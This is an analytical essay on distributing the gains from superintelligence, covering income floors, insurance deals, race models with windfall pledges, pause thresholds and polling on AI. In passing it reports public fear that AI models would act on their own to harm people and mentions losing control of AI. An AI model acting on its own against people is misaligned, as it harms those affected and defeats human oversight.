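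A levy that raised 5% of world output would take a much larger share of income from whoever holds the gains. If the growth happened in one country that produced a quarter of world output, that country would have to give up 20% of its income to pay for everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues argued that a basic income would be easier to defend in such an economy than it is today. A basic income now would be far less generous, take a larger share of output and threaten to reduce the supply of labour. Once machines can do nearly all the work, output falls very little when people stop working.

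### Why zero is the figure to avoid

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that spending 0.1% of its output on foreign aid would give everyone in an otherwise poor world an excellent life. They suggest that it might not matter very much whether such a state gave 0.1%, 1% or 10%, as long as it gave something. They therefore think it is more important to make zero generosity unlikely than to raise average generosity.

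How far this holds depends on how fast extra money loses its value. Suppose a man lives on $1,000 a year, and aid equal to 0.1% of the rich state's output would give him $40,000 more. With a relative risk aversion of 2, that payment gives him 98% of the wellbeing that any amount of money could add. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of his income adds the same amount of wellbeing. The payment is then worth 5.4 doublings, and raising the aid to 10% would add another 6.6, so the increase from 0.1% to 10% matters more to him than the first 0.1%.

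The advice to avoid zero still holds. A 10% chance that the state gives 10% means eleven times as much giving on average as a 90% chance that it gives 0.1%. But with logarithmic utility, the 90% chance of 0.1% is worth 4.8 doublings to the man, and the 10% chance of 10% is worth only 1.2.

Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways to make it unlikely that anyone gets nothing. One is for many actors with different values to each have some influence over the future. The other is to make sure that any actor who becomes overwhelmingly powerful is at least slightly generous.

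Present-day giving by the very rich offers some guidance on whether donations could fund a floor. The philosopher William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, puts the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion. At a 5% return they would earn $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as weak evidence that much greater wealth wouldn't make people give a larger fraction of it. But 6% would be enough for a floor if the economy had grown 53-fold, the givers received all the income and all their donations went to the floor. The 6% is an average over a large group, though. If a single person or company controlled the gains, the floor would depend on that one owner, who might be among those who give nothing.

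### Reasons for the winner to be generous

The three grounds for magnanimity (people's preferences, moral uncertainty and decency) appeal to different motives, and each can fail.

The argument from people's preferences concerns values that go unfunded today only because money is short. A monastery, a group that wants to save a dying language and a charity for stray dogs could all expect funding in a rich enough world, so they have reason to prefer a future where the winner shares its wealth to one where it funds only its own projects. Of the arguments for a guaranteed minimum, this is the closest to the claim that giving people a share wins their support. But the groups with the most to gain are mostly those that already lose out in budget decisions, and a powerful developer could ignore them.

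The argument from moral uncertainty applies to the powerful themselves. Suppose a government thinks there is a 1% chance that wild rivers matter for their own sake. In a moral parliament of 100 seats, the rivers get one delegate. When the budget is tight, she loses every vote. In a very rich economy, she needs only 0.1% of the budget, which the other 99 delegates can give her in exchange for her vote on something they care about. The argument has no effect on a ruler who is certain of his moral view, because he would give that view all 100 seats.

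A guaranteed minimum would cost close to nothing, so even a slight wish to be kind would be enough reason to provide it. But an automated system or an institution with a narrow mandate might have no such wish.

### Insurance while the winner is unknown

Insurance gives selfish contenders a reason to share too. Suppose ten countries each have an income of 1, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being the one that builds superintelligence. The winner's income will rise to 91, while the others stay at 1. With logarithmic utility, each country's expected gain is worth 0.65 doublings of income. If all ten agree beforehand that the winner will hand over a tenth of its income, the winner keeps about 82, each loser ends up with about 2, and the expected gain rises to 1.54 doublings. If they agree to divide everything equally, each has an income of 10 whoever wins, a gain of 3.3 doublings.

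The deal becomes less attractive to a country that learns it is ahead. A country that puts its chance of winning above 51% would refuse an equal division, but it would still accept the 10% levy unless it put its chance above 87%. So a modest share can be in everyone's interest even when an equal one is not. The forum post *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, about the world after artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), also says that the expected benefit of a power-sharing deal shrinks with time, which in theory gives both sides a reason to agree early.

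The same reasoning applies to power. Most people would rather have certain control over their own life than a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives. Both options give control of one life on average, so this preference shows an aversion to risk. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that a scheme should preserve a fairly wide distribution of power, for example through inalienable rights. An income floor would not provide this, because a regime could pay everyone $40,000 a year and still decide where they lived and what they read.

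The insurance argument also covers fewer people than universal benefit does. The girl in Azerbaijan has no chance of building superintelligence, so she has nothing to put into the pool, and the ten countries gain nothing by including her. Her claim has to rest instead on compensation for risk or on the winner's generosity.

A pool of this kind protects its members against losing, but not against the gains being small for everyone. The forum post describes a deal that would cover part of that risk, in which a party that minds risk less accepts a larger share if the world gets rich and a smaller one if it doesn't, in return for more on average. Any such deal needs someone to enforce it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* warns that power-sharing between states would need much stronger mechanisms than exist now, and that a rash early agreement could do great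 harm.

### A floor, an equal share or a proportional share

A promise to share could take several forms. A floor pays a fixed sum whatever the economy does. An equal share divides a fund, set at a fixed percentage of output, equally among everyone, so the payment rises and falls with output. A proportional share divides the same fund in proportion to people's current wealth. The table compares the annual payment per person if the fund is 5% of world output.

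| | Economy grows 10-fold | 53-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of the floor, as a share of output | 26% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Equal share of the fund | $7,600 | $40,000 | $760,000 |
| Proportional share, for a person with a tenth of average wealth | $760 | $4,000 | $76,000 |
| Proportional share, for a person with ten times average wealth | $76,000 | $400,000 | $7.6 million |

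A floor protects poor people best if growth is disappointing, but the guarantor is also most likely to default then, because the floor would cost a quarter of all output. An equal share never costs more than 5% of output. After thousandfold growth it pays nineteen times as much as the floor, so a person who accepted a fixed sum early on would have done better with a share.

Giving people shares in proportion to what they already own keeps them ranked roughly as they are now. This fits the criterion of continuity and appeals to elites who could otherwise obstruct a deal. But it gives nothing to people who own nothing, so it fails the criterion of universal benefit.

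The same floor is also worth much more to some people than to others. To the girl's family, $40,000 each might be many times their present income. An American who consumes $40,000 a year and loses her job to AI would be no better off with it. The money adds nothing to her *G* in the formula for the risk a selfish person would accept, so she should refuse any risk unless she gains in other ways, such as better medicine. A developer who wanted acceptance in rich countries would need to offer more than the sum that looks generous as a world average.

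### Drexler's case for near-universal agreement

The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, has gone furthest in developing the idea that generosity can be inexpensive. He uses the word "Paretotopia" for a future in which almost everyone gains. The name comes from "Pareto improvement", economists' term for a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. He argues that when the prospective gains are vast, each party can get most of what it wants by sharing, while trying to take everything adds little and puts the gains at risk.

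Suppose two rival powers each control half of an economy. They can share its growth equally, or one can try to seize the whole economy and, if it fails, end up with only what it has today. If the economy will grow by 50%, then with logarithmic utility, sharing is worth 0.58 doublings of a power's current resources and a successful seizure is worth 1.58, so an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 37%. If the economy will grow a thousandfold, sharing is worth about 10 doublings and a successful seizure about 11, which raises the threshold to 91%. The threshold is higher still if wellbeing levels off faster.

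This works only if both powers believe in the growth. A government that expects AI to add 50% to the economy will act on the first calculation, even if the second turns out to be right. The comparison also assumes, like Bostrom's galaxy argument, that someone will build superintelligence, so it isn't a reply to people who would rather not have it at all.

### Where cheap generosity runs out

Money can't satisfy everyone who wants to be ahead of others. Positional goods are things whose value depends on having more or better than other people, such as the best house in town or the most influence over a government. Growth can produce more houses, but a town still has only one best house. A cheap floor also leaves people with no other income at a low rank. If the floor costs 5% of output, such a person gets exactly 5% of the average income, which today would be $760 a year, or about $2 a day.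 At the future floor she could buy far more food and medicine than someone on $2 a day, but she would do no better in an auction for land by the sea. If the levy fell to 1%, her income would fall to 1% of the average.

Some values also have no limit on the resources they can absorb. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this can be true even of selfish wants, although economists often assume that people tire of spending on themselves, so that anyone rich enough ends up spending most of an extra dollar on others. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want 2,000 happy copies of himself, or want to collect galaxies. If he values each galaxy as much as the last, the insurance argument won't persuade him, because a certain 5% of the galaxies is worth the same to him as a 5% chance of all of them. He might still accept a levy of a quarter of 1%, but a 5% levy would take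 away 5% of what he wants, whereas somebody with logarithmic utility would lose only 0.07 of the value of a doubling of resources.

Other disagreements aren't about resources. The magnanimity criterion covers only values that meet little objection apart from the resources they use, so it leaves out anything that many people want to forbid. *Better Futures* makes a wry comparison with illegal drugs, which Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* summarizes. Most rich countries have banned MDMA, and someone who believes that pleasure is the only good could see this as a ban on the best goods money can buy. More wealth doesn't settle that kind of dispute, but technology sometimes can. Bostrom and colleagues expect that meat grown without animals would remove the conflict between people who want to eat meat and people who want to protect animals.

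The floor could become unaffordable if digital minds also received it. Bostrom observed in 2003 that once someone has built an artificial mind, each further copy costs almost nothing apart from the hardware. In a world that spends 5% of output on the floor, twenty times as many recipients would use up all output. If the number of recipients doubled every month, this would take a little over four months. Human population growth would add only 24% to the cost by the mid-2080s, when United Nations projections reported in *Growing or shrinking?* (Foxen, 2024) have the population peaking at about 10.3 billion.

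Bostrom and colleagues would let people create some new minds without setting money aside for them, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy. They also mention a voting rule under which anyone who makes a copy must split their vote with it. If people had to split their income in the same way, the guaranteed minimum would cost the same however many copies they made. But each copy would be poorer, which is a serious objection if the copies can suffer.

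The growth may also arrive late, or in only a few places. Even with growth of 10% a year, more than three times the IMF's forecast for the world in 2026, a 5% levy couldn't pay for the guaranteed minimum until about 2068, too late for most people now over 50. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that 32 countries now account for 95% of global growth, compared with 54 in April. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. A levy on the gains would therefore fall mainly on a few countries, whose voters would have to agree to send the money abroad.

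People could start receiving a share of output before the economy is big enough to pay the full guaranteed minimum. A 5% levy on this year's world output would give everyone about $760. That would change the life of a family in extreme poverty, though a Californian would hardly notice it.

### How far compromise between values can go

People with unlimited wants can still have reason to strike a deal if they want different things. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, made this case on behalf of people whose main aim is to reduce suffering. Suppose one group wants to fill space with as many thriving settlements as possible and another wants no one in them to suffer. If they fight for control with even odds, each can expect half of what it wants. If they instead build the settlements with safeguards that use 5% of the resources, the first group gets 95% of what it wants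 and the second gets nearly all.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how close such bargains could bring the world to the best achievable future. They doubt that most people will come to share the correct moral view and act on it. They think the most likely route to a great future is for some people to hold the right values and trade with everyone else.

How much a person gains from compromise depends on what she values. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention someone who thinks things are about as good as they can get if she, her friends and her family live well and the rest of the future isn't terrible. A guaranteed minimum that included good medicine would give her nearly everything she wants. People whose values concern how the whole universe is used get much less, and may disagree with each other. Two people who both believe that only pleasure matters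 could still disagree about which experiences are the most pleasurable. If most experiences fall far short of the best, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think, each would regard the resources the other controlled as largely wasted.

Threats could undo these bargains. A group that knows what its rivals most hate can threaten to bring it about unless they give in, and some threats may be carried out. Forethought considers such threats hard to prevent and warns that they could leave the future worse than nothing. It also lists intense concentration of power as an obstacle, since a party that already controls everything has little reason to trade. The girl in Azerbaijan would be badly placed in either case, because she has nothing to trade and can't threaten anyone.

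## Whether shared gains slow a race between developers

Unlike people with no role in developing AI, the companies and governments that build it have bargaining power, because each of them can slow down. Safety work takes time, so a developer who fears that a rival will finish first has a reason to skimp on it. Bostrom argued in 2014 that developers would have less to fight over if everyone stood to benefit equally no matter who won. A formal model of the race and a later extension of it can be used to calculate how much sharing would be needed to slow the race.

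### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models the race as a game between several developers. Each developer has a capability *c*, which measures how fast it could build the system without precautions. The value of *c* is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum *μ* equally likely. Each developer then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work, so a developer's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.

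The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which leaves everyone with 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each losing developer gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals. A developer with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins. At enmity 0.4, a rival's success is 40% as bad as a disaster, and at enmity 1 it is just as bad.

Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.3. That gives the follower almost a 30% chance of winning safely, whereas staying behind is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to stay ahead, until that safety reaches 0.2. At that point the follower could win only by abandoning all precautions, and would gain nothing.

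If enmity is only 0.5, the follower gets half the leader's safety by staying behind, so it gives up sooner and the leader can keep a safety of 0.4. In general, the follower is indifferent when *s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, where Δ is the size of the lead. The leader's safety is therefore

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

A race can become safer if the leader gets further ahead or if its rivals mind losing less. Sharing the gains is one way to make them mind less.

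Averaging over all the capabilities that *n* developers might have gives the risk of disaster:

1 − *μ* / (*e*(*n* + 1)) if *μ* is less than *e*; otherwise add (*μ* − *e*)^(*n*+1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*^*n*).

With two developers, a maximum capability (*μ*) of 0.5 and enmity of 1, the risk is 1 − 0.5/3, or 83%. If *μ* is 2 and enmity is 0.5, the same formula gives 23%. When *μ* is low, cutting corners counts for more than skill. Nobody knows the value of *μ* for superintelligence, so the 83% figure is not a forecast.

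More competitors make the race more dangerous. With five developers in the first example, the leader is usually only slightly ahead and the risk is 92%. Knowing rivals' capabilities can also increase the risk. If neither of the two developers knew anyone's capability, including its own, each would choose a safety level of 0.25 and the risk would be 75%. Armstrong and his co-authors found that this kind of ignorance was always the safest condition. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later analysis of the same problem, finds that rivals compete less if they discover they are far apart but cut corners if they discover they are close.

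### Adding a pledge to the model

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added an agreement, made by all developers beforehand, that the winner will give a fraction *t* of the prize to good causes. Developers may dislike those causes, so the model includes a second kind of enmity, *d*, which measures how much they mind the money going there. A developer with *d* = 0 values money given to the causes as much as money it keeps, while one with *d* = 1 is indifferent between the causes getting the money and a disaster.

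A winner who avoids disaster now gets (1 − *t*) + *t*(1 − *d*), which simplifies to 1 − *td*. A loser gets (1 − *t*)(1 − *e*) + *t*(1 − *d*). The difference between winning and losing is (1 − *t*)*e*, where before the pledge it was *e*. What drives the race is this difference as a proportion of what the winner gets, so the developers behave as though their enmity had shrunk by the factor

(1 − *t*) / (1 − *td*).

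In the example with an 83% risk, suppose *d* is 0.2, so developers value a dollar given to the causes as much as 80 cents of their own. If they pledge half the prize, the factor is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and the risk falls to 70%. If they pledge 90%, the factor is 0.1/0.82, or 0.12, and the risk falls to 22%. The table also shows each developer's expected payoff, on a scale where winning safely and keeping everything is worth 1.

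| Share of the prize pledged | Enmity after the pledge | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 83% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.96 | 83% | 0.09 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 79% | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.29 | 47% | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.12 | 22% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.80 |

A pledge to share 5% of the prize cuts the risk in this race by less than one percentage point, because the winner still keeps nearly everything. A levy of that size could eventually pay for the $40,000 floor, but a floor cheap enough to promise easily is too small to slow a race much. Most of the reduction in risk comes from sharing the second half of the prize.

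### When developers would sign

In this example, a pledge to give away most of the prize raises each developer's expected payoff from 0.08 to 0.60. A developer who keeps everything has an even chance of winning, but the race will probably end in disaster. Under the pledge, the winner shares the prize, and the race will probably end safely.

Bova and colleagues calculated how much developers could dislike the causes, *d*, and still do better by pledging the whole prize. The limit is 1 minus the expected payoff without a pledge. In the example the limit is 0.92, so the developers should sign even if they regard the causes as nearly as bad as a disaster. In a milder race, with *μ* at 2 and enmity at 0.5, it is about 0.4. The more dangerous the race, the more developers gain by signing, and in very dangerous races they would sign even if they would rather see a rival win than the causes get the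 money. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers against deliberately making a race more dangerous to get signatures, since the negotiations might fail.

Developers might also sign the pledge later, when they know who is ahead. The leader then does best with the smallest pledge that lets it be fully safe. Suppose again that its lead is 0.2, enmity is 1 and *d* is 0.2. Without a pledge, its safety and payoff are both 0.2. If everyone pledges 83% of the prize, its safety rises to 1 and its payoff to 0.83.

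Since leaders often gain from a pledge even at this stage, Bova and colleagues conclude that developers who signed early would rarely want to leave. That holds for close and dangerous races but is doubtful for the milder race they use as their typical case. In that race, a leader is fully safe without any pledge if its lead is at least 0.5, which happens 56% of the time with two developers. Such a leader gains nothing from the pledge and loses by it, so it would be better off if the agreement collapsed.

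If a developer with a comfortable lead abandoned its promise to share the gains, the race would not become less safe, because that developer has no need to cut corners. But the good causes would get nothing. A promise that rests only on developers' interest in a safe race is therefore likely to fail the people it was meant to benefit precisely when the transition goes well. Someone who wants universal benefit because people are owed it needs a pledge that binds even a developer that wins comfortably.

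### Money for everyone and money for the losers

Bova and colleagues assume the money goes to good causes, so its effect on the race depends on how the losing developer feels about those causes. If the money goes to everyone in equal shares instead, the effect depends on who the loser is and whom it cares about.

Suppose two companies care only about their owners and staff, perhaps ten thousand people each. Each company's own people would receive about a millionth of a fund divided among 8.3 billion people. For these companies *d* is practically 1, so the shrinking factor is too, and the race goes on as before.

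Two governments would do slightly better. If each governs a sixth of the world's population and cares only about its own citizens, it values the fund at a sixth of its size, so *d* is 5/6. Pledging half the prize then lowers the risk from 83% to 81%, and pledging nine tenths lowers it only to 59%.

The model can also describe payments made directly to the losing developer. With enmity 1, the loser gets a fraction *t* of the prize and nothing else, and the winner keeps 1 − *t*. The follower stops trying to overtake when (1 − *t*)(*s* − Δ) equals *ts*, and has no reason to overtake once *t* reaches a half. The table compares the risk of disaster under payments to different recipients.

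| Who receives the pledged money | 10% pledged | 25% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes that developers value at 80% of their own money | 82% | 79% | 74% | 70% |
| Everyone equally; developers are countries with a sixth of the world's people each | 83% | 82% | 81% | 81% |
| Everyone equally; developers are self-interested companies | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| The losing developer | 81% | 75% | 52% | 0% |

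A universal payment is thus a different policy from a payment to rivals, and only the latter reliably slows a race between selfish developers. But paying rivals rewards organisations that were themselves endangering everyone, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that the builders owe compensation to the people they put at risk. It also attracts newcomers, since anyone who could pass for a competitor could claim a share, and more competitors make the race more dangerous unless the shares are equal.

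Diminishing marginal utility would make small payments to rivals more effective than the table implies, because the model measures the prize by its value to the developers, not in dollars. Suppose two developers each have an income of 1 and the winner gains 90. If the winner gives the loser a tenth of that gain, the winner ends up with 82 and the loser with 10. With logarithmic utility, the winner's income has doubled 6.4 times and the loser's 3.3 times, so the loser's gain in utility is more than half the winner's. The risk falls to 65%, compared with 81% if every dollar counted the same. It would be closer to 81% for developers who want money for ever larger projects.

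Universal payments would work better on developers who care about people in general. A laboratory might race mainly because it thinks its rival would keep the gains or misuse them. If the rival's pledge convinced the laboratory that everyone would benefit, *d* would be low and the laboratory's motive for racing would weaken. Greene's point about the motive for racing applies here, but only if the laboratory sincerely wants to benefit humanity and cares more about that outcome than about achieving it itself.

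### Prizes that cannot be divided

The extension assumes that the winner can split the prize and that any part is as good as any other. Bova and colleagues suggest that the prize could also be market share or economic power. Some of what developers want is much harder to transfer.

Suppose money makes up half of the prize in the first example, and the other half is power over rivals, which the winner keeps. Even if the winner gave away all the money, the risk would fall only to 70%. If money makes up a fifth of the prize, the lowest possible risk is 80%.

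For governments the share may well be that small. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence. Advocates expect it to bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for one actor to dominate the world. They fear that an authoritarian state would use this advantage to spread repression and entrench its own rule, and those who want the United States to race usually have China in mind. A promise by either country to send cheques to the other's citizens would not answer this fear.

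Some officials might even prefer disaster to losing the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that leaders could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. The warning recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the race model, preferring disaster to losing would be an enmity above 1, a possibility that Armstrong and his co-authors mention but leave out of their calculations.

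Losing states would want a veto, joint control of the system or some other assurance about how the winner will use its power, rather than money. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest similar measures to reduce enmity, including sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging rival projects. Merging projects also reduces the number of competitors.

### Holdouts and doubtful promises

Everyone benefits when a race becomes safer, including developers who haven't signed a pledge, so each developer has a reason to let the others sign. Bova and colleagues address this by having pledges take effect only if every competitor signs. Each developer then compares a race in which all have pledged with one in which none has.

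The condition is hard to meet when competitors are in countries that don't trust each other, but a partial agreement may still be worth having. Suppose that only one of the two developers in the first example pledges nine tenths of the prize, with *d* at 0.2. When that developer is ahead, its rival loses less by staying behind, so the leader can maintain 3.6 times as much safety as before. When the other developer is ahead, nothing changes. The risk averaged over the two cases is 64%, compared with 83% with no pledges and 22% with two. In this example, the developer who refuses to sign has an expected payoff of 0.28, and signing would raise it to 0.60.

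The calculation also assumes that every promise will be kept. If both developers think a pledge of 90% has only a 50% chance of being kept, it has the same effect as a pledge of 45%, and the risk falls only to 72%. Such doubts are reasonable, because a company rich enough to owe the money may also be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Bova and colleagues reply that developers have so much to gain from a safer race that they have a strong incentive to find ways of binding themselves, but this doesn't guarantee that such ways exist.

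The model also simplifies the race in ways that affect the numbers. Developers choose their level of safety once, and the race ends when one of them wins. Companies therefore cannot react to a rival's progress, and a runner-up cannot go on to build a dangerous system. Bova and colleagues would like later models to allow several winners and repeated negotiation, and to include competitors other than companies.

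### Whether a smaller prize makes a pause easier

States could agree to stop racing instead of racing more carefully. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in the interest of two rival states. In their model, each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The 15% is an estimate based on surveys of AI researchers.

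A state that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and plays the same role as enmity. Both states suffer damage *C* in a catastrophe. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a rival's victory could be as bad as a disaster, but here *C* can be large enough to make a disaster far worse than any defeat. Who wins depends partly on luck, to a degree set by *σ*, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

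A state does better by pausing, provided its rival pauses too, if

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × (its chance of losing if both pause) − 1,

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. If the two states are level and *σ* is 0.1, a winner-take-all race (*W* = 1) puts the threshold at 1.6, so a mutual pause can hold only if both think a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. If *W* is 0.7, the threshold drops to 0.8. A smaller winner's advantage therefore makes a pause considerably easier to sustain.

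The threshold at which a state would pause even while its rival raced is much higher than this one, at 8.9 when the winner takes all and 5.9 when *W* is 0.7. In the wide range of cases between the two thresholds, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust.

The state that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. If the leader is ahead by 0.1, it has about a 73% chance of winning when both pause. In a winner-take-all race, its threshold for pausing is 0.4 and its rival's is 2.8. Lowering *W* to 0.7 brings the leader's threshold below zero, so it would pause however mild the catastrophe, but the rival's is still nearly 1.7. A state that expects to lose has the most to gain from a sprint. An offer to share would therefore have to target that state above all, which a promise of equal payments to everyone in the world does not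 do.

Roussel and colleagues don't model any payments. Their *W* covers hostility between the states, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and the speed at which victory turns into military superiority. Sharing money would reduce *W* only to the extent that the winner's advantage is financial. They put most of their hope in *C*, arguing that experts, governments and the public have become more worried about losing control of AI since 2023. Uncertainty also helps. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 in a winner-take-all race between equals lowers the threshold to about 0.8, the same effect as cutting *W* to 0.7.

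The threshold also depends on the assumed risk from racing: if that risk were 5% rather than 15%, the threshold between equals in a winner-take-all race would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. And the model treats each state as a single rational actor, although a government facing an election in two years may care more about being seen to lead.

### Whether anyone gains by racing

All of this assumes that developers have something to gain by racing, which their share of the benefits must offset. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that they do. They start with the standard model, a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. On an arbitrary scale, each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

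They then revise these values. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because racing increases several separate dangers, including war, misuse and loss of control. They lower the value of racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Advances may come in many small steps, none of which is decisive. AI companies currently have too little security to keep a determined state from stealing their models, and rivals can sabotage a project that gets too far ahead. They raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation brings benefits of its own. In the revised table, each side does best to show restraint if the other does. The numbers only represent an order of preference, so this result depends on whether governments would rank the outcomes this way.

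If developers would hold back as long as their rivals did, they don't need to be paid to do so. They need to know that their rivals are holding back too, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress ways to verify and enforce agreements. Their list of six kinds of cooperation, which they admit is incomplete, includes joint safety research and measures against misuse but not dividing the profits. They also decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, which is the situation advocates of racing think they are in.

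It is unclear whether that belief is accurate. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public conduct, and cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a race almost entirely to people connected with the United States. They think the story could cause the race it describes. Enmity in the race model also depends on belief. If a government comes to think that losing would be catastrophic, its enmity rises whether or not it is right, and the leader's safety falls in proportion. Correcting an exaggerated fear could therefore reduce the risk as much as a very large pledge. In the first example, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk to 67%, a slightly larger reduction than pledging half the prize produces.

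Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024, recommending that the United States build up a lead and then spend part of it on safety. The race model partly supports him, since a leader's safety rises with its lead. But the model assumes that capabilities are fixed before the race starts. If a leader's attempt to pull ahead makes its rivals try harder, the lead may not grow, and the rivals' enmity may increase. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a government seeking dominance in AI would choose to spend its lead on safety.

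### Testing the models on people

These results are deduced from assumed payoffs. None of the papers behind them reports an experiment in which people or AI systems compete for a shared prize. The closest work Bova and colleagues discuss is a series of simulations by The Anh Han and others, in which companies copy successful strategies instead of calculating the best one. The simulated companies often ignored safety norms unless a policy rewarded compliance. Bova and colleagues think such simulations could include a windfall clause, which would show whether their result holds when competitors learn by imitation.

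Researchers could test the models' predictions in a laboratory with volunteers and modest sums of money. Players would choose how much risk to take to win a prize, with a chance that everybody loses everything. If the race model is right, giving half the prize to the runner-up should make players much more careful, while giving the same amount to a large group of strangers should hardly change their behaviour unless they care about the strangers. A small share should make little difference in either case, except to players for whom the first few dollars matter most.

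## What the public objects to in AI and whether a share changes it

Developers can agree to slow down, and the public can also slow them with votes, lawsuits and protests. Pollsters have measured how many people object to AI and why, but hardly any have tested whether a share of the gains would change their minds.

### How many people object

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. When the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast. Blue Rose Research (2026) got a similar result from 6,594 people in March, when 57% said AI was moving too fast and 2% too slowly.

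People can want AI to slow down without rejecting it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, yet preferred slowing development to stopping it. Opinion was friendlier a few years earlier, when Zhang and Dafoe (2019) found in *Artificial Intelligence* that more Americans supported developing AI than opposed it. Nobody had promised them a share, so people can support AI without one, at least while its effects seem remote. But most respondents were probably not thinking of superintelligence, so a share could still be necessary for people to accept it.

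The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about superintelligence more directly in a survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Of these, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported the present course of fast, unregulated development. The Institute campaigns for a ban, and its question offered safety as the condition for going ahead, so respondents could not say whether a share of the gains would also have satisfied them. A majority expected someone to build superhuman AI anyway, which does not mean they accepted it.

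In a May 2026 poll of the British public by the Policy Institute at King's College London, 65% thought the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% thought society would share them fairly. The British MP Byrne (2026) quotes these results in *A Piece of the Machine*.

The widest international survey is smaller and less representative. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* surveyed 1,041 people from 64 countries about the economy they want from AI. Of these, 72% said AI had clearly improved their daily lives, but 60% expected it to reduce the number of good jobs over the next decade. The researchers recruited participants online, and two-thirds were under 35, so the results don't represent any country's population.

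### Which objections a payment could answer

ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked 2,545 American adults in October 2026 which consequences of AI carry a high risk. The figures in the middle column below come from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The last column applies the distinction between harms that money can and can't compensate for.

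| Consequence of AI | Americans who see a high risk | What a payment could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% | Compensate some victims afterwards |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% | Replace wages, but not work |
| People unable to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | Nothing |
| More economic inequality | 54% | Reduce it, if the payment is large enough |
| Human extinction | 33% | Make up for a small risk, but not a large one |

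Inequality is the only one of these objections that money could fully resolve, and many opponents of AI don't worry much about it. Among Republicans, 58% opposed a new data centre in their community, but only 36% saw a high risk of more inequality. So at least 22% of Republicans opposed a data centre without seeing a high risk that AI would increase inequality.

In the same poll, Americans were evenly split on whether AI is good for them personally (50% good, 49% bad), but 57% thought it bad for society. Some people therefore think AI is good for them but bad for society, and a personal share would increase their gain without addressing that concern.

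Job loss is the most common worry that money can partly address. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, who can picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night. A guaranteed income could replace his wages, but it would help him less if he also values the work.

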